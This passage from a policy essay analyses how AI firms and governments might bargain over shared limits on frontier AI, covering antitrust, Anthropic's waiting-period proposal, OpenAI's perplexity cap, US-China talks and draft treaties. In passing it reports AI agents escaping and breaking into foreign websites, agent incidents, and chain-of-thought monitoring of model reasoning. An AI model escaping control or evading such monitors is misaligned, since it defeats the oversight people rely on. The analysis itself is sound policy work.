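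On these views, sharing safety information carries less legal risk than agreeing on speed. In 2014, the two antitrust agencies said that companies could usually share technical details of cyber threats, because these differ from information about prices, output or business plans. Mondaq's analysis suggests that AI firms could share model vulnerabilities and incident reports on a similar basis. Agreeing on training investment, release dates or the pace of development is riskier, because a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict output. Each firm may still slow down on its own. New guidance from the agencies would reduce the uncertainty but would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

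A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is similarly narrow. According to Kitson, it would give a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption.

Antitrust law is therefore most permissive where the firms' interests conflict least. They can all benefit from learning about the same attack, but a common pace of development helps some more than others. Antitrust law also makes side payments difficult, because a leader paying a follower to train fewer models would look like a cartel paying a member to cut production. If a limit requires compensation, a government would probably have to arrange or at least authorise it. Amodei conceded in his September essay that some forms of coordination would need government support.

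### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed a new kind of limit. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader pacing of the frontier. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

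| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit restricts | Using a new model to build the next one; training or releasing models that pose an unacceptable risk | Moving past successive levels of capability |
| How to measure it | A wait of 60 to 90 days; tests by government agencies or licensed testers | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
| When a firm may proceed | When the wait ends, and if the government does not object | When developers have shown that their safeguards are adequate |
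| Who enforces it | The government, by law | Shared industry standards, with no enforcer named |
| Who probably pays most | The firm whose research gains most from its newest model | The firm closest to the next level |

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's call for a legal power to block dangerous deployments. His November proposal, as summarised in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), would also require companies to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release, subject to a defined administrative process. If blocked, a firm could lose its investment in research as well as its sales.

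Congress could adopt both proposals, requiring a waiting period and also forbidding models above some level of capability. The parties in the earlier example, by contrast, had to choose between a pause and a ceiling. The firms could still disagree about how long the wait should be, where to set the capability limit, and which developers each rule should cover.

### Who would pay for a waiting period

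Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A developer can use a more capable model to speed up work on the next, which may then speed up the work further. The wait interrupts this loop and gives people time to study the new model. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

Suppose a new model would let a firm do research 20 per cent faster. During a 90-day wait, the firm would lose 18 days' work at its old pace. If the model would double that pace, the firm would lose 90 days' work. The rule therefore slows a firm only slightly while AI contributes little to research, but much more if AI begins to improve itself quickly. The rule restricts only research, so a firm could still sell the model during the wait unless another rule prevented it.

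Anthropic would bear a large share of the burden of shared limits. Its Claude models write more than 80 per cent of the code it adds to its own systems. The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The burden on Google might also be large, since one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

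Followers could lose much less, depending on how the law defined a frontier model. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, but only for new models that advance the frontier, and it exempts safety work. If Congress adopted a similar definition, a follower could use each new model immediately until it caught up with the leader. The wait would then narrow the gap, as a capability ceiling does. If every large developer had to wait, followers would lose more and the ranking would probably change less.

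### What perplexity measures, and whom it would bind

Eight days before Altman and Brockman's post, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed the measure they adopted. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it has not seen in training. Developers usually report its logarithm:

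log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's published scores. The last two columns show the converted scores, assuming natural logarithms.

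| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to resolve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Small improvements in the score have therefore come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki admits that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at each level, and that OpenAI does not know what will appear in the next range. A limit at 0.70 would give firms a definite place to stop, which the threshold experiments suggest is valuable, but firms would be guessing where the danger begins.

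Pachocki wants developers to stay within a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

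Who gains also depends on whether the limit would lift for every firm at once. If one firm invented a better monitor and all firms could then proceed, the others would benefit from its safety research. If each firm had to prove that its own safeguards worked, the firm with the best safety research could get a head start. Pachocki's wording fits the first arrangement better, while Altman and Brockman's demand that developers demonstrate their safeguards fits the second.

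The choice of units could also favour some firms. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with prediction errors totalling 76 points. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.76, while one that splits it into 110 scores 0.69, which would already be inside OpenAI's danger range. Three OpenAI employees replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would indeed remove the difference. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint is that a firm seeking a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

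The test data are a harder problem because the published scores come from OpenAI's internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Rivals could not reproduce the scores without access to that code, and a model trained by OpenAI might predict it unusually well. A fair limit would need a neutral set of texts that no developer had trained on.

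Perplexity also mainly reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then improve the model in post-training, for example by rewarding correct answers. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that a limit on pretraining would leave post-training unrestricted. A firm that is especially good at post-training could keep improving its models, while a firm that relied on better pretraining would have to stop. He also thinks a developer could deliberately worsen its score without losing much useful ability. Davidmanheim considers most other measures easier to game but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough.

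Stein-Perlman would prefer a cap on computing power. That would put more of the burden on the firms with the most chips, whereas a perplexity limit would bind whichever firm had the best pretrained model, however the firm built it. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) favours a perplexity limit over a limit on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. A follower with few chips and efficient methods would prefer the cap on computing power.

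Outsiders cannot tell which firm would reach the limit first unless OpenAI's rivals publish comparable scores. OpenAI acted first even though its figures, as Pachocki acknowledged, give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. The Vanguard USA found no mention in OpenAI's post or early press coverage of another developer agreeing.

### Whether regulation would protect the incumbents

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, criticised Amodei's plan. He argues that rules for frontier firms would let incumbents with "armies of lawyers" shut out competitors. The concern is that many compliance costs are fixed, so they weigh more on smaller firms. If audits cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a firm that earns $50 billion, but 10 per cent at one that earns $500 million.

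Rules that applied only to frontier models would affect a challenger trying to build its first one, but not a start-up that builds products on other companies' models. An audit would cost the challenger far less than its training runs. Delay could hurt it more than the cost of the audit. If a government withheld permission for three months, both the challenger and the incumbent would have to wait, but the incumbent could still earn money from its existing models.

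Parts of Amodei's plan would also cost the incumbents money. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to adopt stricter rules in most areas and that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits. A firm interested only in keeping out competitors would have little reason to ask for either. But separate state rules would add fixed costs, which a large firm could again absorb more easily than a small one.

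Critics also ask who would do the checking. Hot Air, a partisan commentary site, charges that many AI safety organisations have financial and personal ties to Anthropic and would end up controlling its competitors. Such ties do not show that an auditor would be biased, and under Amodei's plan government agencies could do the testing themselves. Still, a trailing firm is unlikely to let in evaluators it believes are loyal to the leading firm, so the choice of auditor is part of the bargain. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei does not say how to restrain the officials who could block a model.

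Mowshowitz is more worried that the checks will be too weak. He writes that the labs have let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, have not given them the full employee-like access they promised. He also expects that a firm could meet a requirement for risk reports without revealing much. Weak checks would put more of the burden on firms that cooperate fully, because those firms would expose more of their methods and problems than their rivals would.

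### What the firms' own pauses cost

By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and postponed the full internal use of another. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay. According to The Straits Times, the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

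Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. That is probably an upper estimate, since Anthropic's researchers could keep improving their methods and then train a better model in January. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which gives no sign that investors expected heavy losses, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

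OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It said this came at a "real competitive cost" but published no estimate of it. Artificial Analysis still ranked OpenAI second in mid-November, but a model on sale by then may have finished most of its training before the pause. The pause could therefore hurt OpenAI's competitive position later, by delaying a future model.

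Rivals copied some forms of restraint more readily than others. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising evaluators access, and the White House accord extended outside auditing to more companies. But the Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to incidents involving its own agents, so OpenAI probably did not pause in return for Anthropic's concession. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed similar standards.

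Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It may have taken other precautions that slowed it down, but it did not match Anthropic's pause in releases, which had only recently begun. A firm that holds back its next model while a rival keeps releasing models risks losing customers, but it can admit evaluators without delaying a product. This would explain why the practice of admitting evaluators spread between firms and pausing did not, although a few months of behaviour by a few firms cannot rule out other explanations.

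Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require. The difference is consistent with the usual argument for a shared limit, that a firm will accept more restraint if its competitors do too. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. But a firm gives up little by recommending a long wait when Congress is unlikely to impose one, and in September Kitson described the chances of AI legislation before the end of the year as slim.

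## How governments have bargained over shared limits

A law passed by Congress would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, so limiting both requires the two governments to act together. The United States and China have held official talks on the dangers of AI since 2024 but have not agreed on any limit on its development. Their agreements cover human control of weapons, a channel for reporting incidents, and further talks.

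| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for | Talks on runaway AI and misuse; a channel for incidents; protection of American models against copying | Relief from controls on AI chips; AI that stays under human control |
| Offered | Licences to buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip | A suspension of its own export controls on rare earths until November 2026 |
| Refused | International regulation of superintelligence; sales of the most advanced chips | A slowdown; outside access to the inner workings of its models |

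Neither government presented its offer as payment for a limit on AI. Both offers belonged to a wider easing of their trade dispute.

### Switzerland and Peru, 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping prepared the way for the first talks when they met near San Francisco in 2023. The American delegation went to Switzerland the next year hoping to discuss AI that escapes human control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated this danger as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the Americans also raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry had put its North America department in charge, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance.

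Beijing may have been attempting issue linkage by making relief on chips a condition for discussing limits. Or it may have had no interest in limits and used the meeting to complain about something it cared about more. The choice of delegation fits both readings, because diplomats who manage relations with Washington are a natural choice both for trading one subject against another and for a meeting about American pressure. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. A government that thinks this way will distrust even a fair offer, because it will assume that the terms hide an advantage for the other side.

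In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up AI models, chips or sales, and both made the same commitment regardless of which led in AI, so they had no gains or costs to divide. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue with China, but he says it did not seem particularly interested.

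### Chips and guardrails in Beijing

American interest revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic held back Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted an emergency channel with China. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything.

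In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubts that there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead. He says that the United States will draw up rules based on its own practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". His position is what Krasner's account of powerful states would predict, and it gives China good reason to expect terms that favour the United States.

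Trump and Xi discussed guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips at the same summit. Shortly before they met, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or as many as 750,000 in total, according to The Next Web. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that China's AI computing power in October 2025 equalled that of 231,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip of similar speed. Such counts miss many data centres, but the licences were still large enough to matter.

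No H200 had shipped when the summit ended, and in November Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips. If he is right, the licences were worth much less to Beijing than one would expect from their number, and more licences like them would be a poor side payment for restraint. Chinese buyers might respond differently to an offer of Nvidia's best chips, which Washington has refused to sell.

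DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* places the chip licences alongside China's decision to suspend its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026. Either government could reverse its concession if the other went back on its word.

On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that China and the United States would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues and predicted that the talks would lean towards export controls and the governance of models. A team that handles chips, minerals and AI together can more easily trade a concession on one for a concession on another. But trade officials may not know what a limit on training would involve,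 and a tariff dispute could delay a safety agreement.

### What the September summit produced

In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the first official AI dialogue with China under Trump. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Some Americans suspected Beijing of claiming to be behind in order to win easier terms. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington came to believe China had done this when it joined the World Trade Organization and in cybersecurity talks under President Obama.

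A country that admits weakness should normally get worse terms, but it can get better ones if the stronger side accepts that poorer countries should have lighter obligations. Rich countries accepted this in the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

Washington also wanted to protect its models. In April, a White House memo had accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the September agenda. Asking China to crack down on distillation was a large request because, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of what distillation contributes, an effective crackdown could widen the gap between American and Chinese models by around six months. The reported results of the summit do not include a Chinese promise to do so.

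The United States and China discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On the day Xi came to the White House, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted Trump as saying he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control. Their positions may have been closer than the headlines implied, since a government can want human control of AI without wanting its development to slow.

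The White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

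Even this threshold could favour one side. If it covered every AI agent that broke into a foreign website, the United States would probably have had more to report in 2026, because the best-known escapes involved American models. China might have more to explain if the threshold covered cyberattacks that people carried out with AI, since Bessent says attackers are using Chinese models. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

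### The unwritten understanding at Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The administration may have wanted leverage, but there is no sign that it offered to lift the new rules in return for anything. It was also facing criticism at home over its ties to Nvidia's former chief executive.

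At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he thought the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American labs still had to keep their lead.

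The understanding covers more than the agreement in Peru, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but neither side seems to have written it down. VOA did not find it in any statement released after the talks. China's account mentioned preventing risks and keeping AI under human control but did not name any limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise is so loose that each side can decide how much it has promised, as with the Paris climate pledges.

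Trump went further at a press briefing on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. Days earlier in Shenzhen, he had declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may have changed his mind under pressure from a series of technology outages at home, or he may have been describing the military understanding in grander terms. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that was due to meet by November.

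Trump also said that he would sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, although China would then make its own. If Chinese chips are improving quickly, Washington would get more for an offer to sell chips now than later. Bessent believes that Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, in which case Washington would lose little by waiting. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, and Bessent has been more hawkish, though he plays down the difference. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder which concessions the administration would deliver.

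### Why neither side wants to freeze the ranking

Export controls reduce Washington's need for a shared limit because they slow China without slowing the United States. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. An official who sees the risks this way will accept a limit only if it protects the American lead.

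The most direct statement of the Chinese position is an article from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. The article rejected a slowdown and called for American firms to disclose first. It is not an official offer, but an article from this institute is unlikely to differ much from official thinking.

The safety argument for asking American firms to disclose first is that their models caused most of the known incidents of 2026, and other countries cannot judge the danger without information from the developers. But disclosure could also help a country that is behind catch up. The dispute resembles the one over the Baruch Plan in 1946, when each side wanted the other to take the first risky step. China would be reluctant to disclose in turn. Chatham House considers it unable to accept inspections that give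 outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

A close follower has the strongest reason to refuse a freeze. In the opening example, a pause gave the leader 6 points and the follower 3. Suppose a race gives 8 points to whoever ends up ahead and nothing to the other.

| Follower's chance of overtaking | Leader's value of racing | Follower's value of racing | Response to the pause |
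|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | The follower refuses unless the leader pays it more than 1 point |
| 30% | 5.6 | 2.4 | Both accept |
| 20% | 6.4 | 1.6 | The leader refuses unless the follower pays it more than 0.4 points |

A follower with an even chance of overtaking the leader would reject the pause, which freezes the ranking, but accept the ceiling, which gives it 6 points. Rejecting the pause is therefore weak evidence that a follower would reject every limit.

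If the two sides agree on the odds, some payment can make the pause acceptable to both in every row, because the race is worth 8 points in total and the pause 9. But they may disagree. If the leader thinks the follower has a 20 per cent chance of winning and the follower thinks it has 50, the leader expects 6.4 points from the race and the follower expects 4. Together they would demand at least 10.4 points, more than the pause provides, so no payment would satisfy both. The actual situation may be close to this. American officials are confident of keeping their lead, and by McGuire's account Chinese officials are close enough to believe they can catch up.

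The evidence on who is right is mixed. China has neither caught up nor fallen further behind since 2023. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Swiss talks, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top labs had complained of a shortage of computing power and that some thought they might never catch up. If Beijing came to share that pessimism, it would find a freeze more attractive, because a freeze would at least stop the leading country from pulling further ahead, but the same pessimism would make the leading country less willing to stop.

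All of this assumes that both countries want the same thing from AI. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy, sees the United States as focused on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and China as focused on spreading AI through its factories and other industries. In that case China would lose little from a capability ceiling, and Beijing could ask why it should give up anything to stop a danger that only American companies are creating.

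American officials and researchers have often doubted this account. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that many in the American AI community cannot believe China has no such programme. Sullivan accepts that Chinese leaders care less about general intelligence than American ones do. But a government with no ambitions at the frontier should welcome a limit that binds mainly its rival. If it rejects one anyway, it may have more ambition than it admits, or it may fear that Washington would later extend the limit to ordinary industrial uses.

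### Countries that depend on foreign AI

Governments without frontier developers worry about losing access to advanced AI as well as about accidents. Chatham House finds that the fear of losing access has made middle powers less willing to pursue strict rules, and that many developing countries care more about obtaining computing power and data than about writing their own regulations. The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that this fear was justified. A shared limit might make these countries safer, but it would also leave Washington and Beijing to decide who could use the most powerful systems already built.

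On 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States and would penalise those that tried. If he does this, Asian countries that host data centres and are already losing Chinese customers because of the export rules could lose American investment too.

China has been courting some of the same governments. At a conference in Shanghai in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. The United States leads the Pax Silica grouping, which Chatham House describes as built on supply chains and economic advantage. While the two compete for partners, a smaller country can ask each for better terms.

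It would lose some of that leverage if they agreed to restrict exports together. In May, Bessent spoke of a protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The two leading powers would gain from such a protocol without giving up anything to each other, but other governments might see it as the start of another Non-Proliferation Treaty, reserving the best technology for those who already have it.

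Some researchers want middle powers to build a frontier model together. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. ChinaTalk gives a larger American advantage, a factor of 16, but it compares labs rather than countries. Middle powers that rely on foreign models risk poor terms, stolen data or a sudden cut-off, but if they avoid those models they risk falling behind in industry and defence. Models that anyone can download reduce this dependence, but they trail the frontier, and governments could stop their release once they became dangerous enough.

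The proposed partnership would share the cost of training, which does not depend on how many countries use the finished model. The authors project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster used for it will cost $20.6 billion. European commitments already exceeded €20 billion, including plans for five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. By the memo's count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

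The project would be harder than these numbers make it look. Many of the 87 may already work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave. The European money is also small next to the $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Abecassis and colleagues answer that the partnership could concentrate on a few promising methods, as DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did when they came close to the frontier for less money.

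Even a model somewhat behind the frontier could improve its owners' outside option, and the memo describes such models as valuable cards in future negotiations. But the project would complicate a deal between Washington and Beijing by adding a third party, which in Barrett's theory can be enough to undermine full cooperation. The project's members would also have good reason to oppose a pause, because it could stop them before they had a competitive model. A compute threshold set near the current frontier would suit them better, since they could keep building until they reached it.

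Britain, which cannot restrain the United States or China by itself, has called for a global pact, which would give it a place in the talks. Barrett's work suggests that such a pact would attract many members most easily if it required little of them. Chatham House has a similar worry about the United Nations, where the need for consensus can reduce an agreement to whatever the least willing member accepts. The pact might achieve more if the United States and China settled the main terms first, but the other members would then have little say in them.

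### A dispute over shares or a lack of interest

Neither government has publicly proposed a cap on computing power, a length for a pause, or a capability that both should give up. When Trump said in September that he wanted to leave AI where it was, he rejected limits in general and did not ask for better ones. The record up to December 2026 therefore mostly shows governments that did not want to limit development.

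That reluctance, however, has a lot to do with what each side would gain or lose relative to the other. American policymakers oppose limits because they expect a winner to take everything and intend to be the winner. The Chinese delegation in 2024 complained about chips when asked about safety, and the CICIR article objected to who would have to disclose first. China has come closer to naming terms than the United States has, although it has never promised to accept a limit in return for relief on chips. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is holding out for better terms or would refuse any terms, as was also the case with American policy towards the Soviet Union in 1955.

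The GCSP commentary is more hopeful, noting that South Korean rules, a Chinese technical framework and a draft American bill all use roughly 10^26 arithmetic operations in training to identify the systems that need the closest scrutiny. In June, Trump also ordered a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. These measures are good evidence that the governments worry about some of the same dangers, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a shared limit, because each government applies them to its own developers, can change them whenever it likes, and concedes nothing to a rival.

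Verification may be a further obstacle. Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control would predict China's unwillingness to open its models to outsiders, and American firms guard their methods too. But the talks have not yet shown whether verification would block a deal, because negotiators have not chosen anything to limit and so have nothing to inspect.

So far the two governments have bargained hard over chips and minerals but very little over limits on AI. The joint guardrails that Trump announced could change that. If negotiators start arguing about which models the guardrails cover, or which side has to open its records first, those arguments would be better evidence of distributional bargaining over AI limits than anything either government has said in public.

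## Which agreement designs handle unequal gains and costs

Washington and Beijing have not decided what to limit, but several researchers have drafted agreements they could sign. Under these drafts, a leader and a follower would have to do very different things, and much of the difference comes from the cap itself, apart from any payments or penalties.

### Five ways to set a cap

Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the follower has 40. By ChinaTalk's figures, a 16-fold advantage is worth about 13 months, or 3.25 months for each doubling. The leader's 2.5-fold advantage is therefore worth about 4.3 months.

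| Rule | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Lead from computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap of 40 | 40 (loses 60) | 40 (loses 0) | 1.0 | None |
| Freeze | 100 (loses 0) | 40 (loses 0) | 2.5 | 4.3 months |
| 20 per cent cut for both | 80 (loses 20) | 32 (loses 8) | 2.5 | 4.3 months |

The equal cap puts the whole burden on the leader. The percentage cut also takes more from the leader than from the follower, but the ratio between them stays the same. The follower therefore gives up 8 units without improving its relative position, and it gains only if the cut makes both sides safer.

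A freeze lets both sides keep their chips but prevents growth. If both had planned to double, the leader forgoes 100 units and the follower 40. If only the follower had planned to double, it forgoes 40 units and the leader forgoes nothing.

Negotiators could also choose a ratio between these extremes, as they did for battleships. At 5:3, the lead from computing power would shrink to about 2.4 months. The leader could cut to 67 units while the follower stays at 40, or stay at 100 while the follower grows to 60. The leader would find the second option easier to accept, but it would raise total computing power from 140 units to 160, even though the agreement is meant to slow AI down.

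A cap on the size of each training run narrows the gap between the best new models but leaves the leader most of its commercial advantage. Suppose no run may use more than 10 units at a time. Both sides can then train equally large models, but the leader can do ten such runs at once and the follower only four. The leader can also use its spare chips to serve more customers.

### One threshold for everyone

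The most detailed draft treaty puts a cap on training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it. Their thresholds apply to every country:

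- Training runs above 10^24 operations are illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs need no approval.
- Developers may train existing models further, but only with up to 10^23 operations.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would stop large training runs in both countries. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run continuously for two years to reach the illegal level.

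Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes" the American lead, though American firms would keep part of it. They could still sell their existing models, which are better than the Chinese ones, and they have more chips to run them on. But they would give up the chance to extend their lead. The remaining lead could also shrink, because each year developers have found ways to reach a given capability with a third of the computing power needed the year before. If that continued, a training run at the legal limit in two years would be as productive as one nine times larger today. The draft therefore also bans much of the research behind such improvements.

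The draft treaty includes no payments between the leader and the follower, but it gives each a veto. The United States and China are the only initial members of its governing council, and every council decision to act needs both countries' agreement. Council members also pay the treaty's regular budget. American chip owners could keep their property at monitored sites, and if the US government seized it, the US Constitution would require compensation. The draft does not compensate AI firms for the growth they would forgo.

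Other countries would get access to chips by joining, since members could normally buy from one another and sales to outsiders would normally be blocked. Members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models, and could impose sanctions. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage and military strikes against projects that aim at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this pressure is needed because a halt by the two leading countries alone would probably last only a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

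There is a serious risk that other members would resent these terms. The United States and China could amend the treaty without any other member's consent, even though the others would also have to open their data centres and pass on the costs to their own firms. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty over a division of rights that was less lopsided than this one.

The two leading powers' vetoes also apply to lifting the limits, so if either country does well under the halt, it could block the restart or demand something in return for allowing it. A country may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. This requirement makes the treaty much harder to break but also more frightening to sign, because a government that regretted joining could not return to the position it had before.

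### A ceiling that rises for both sides

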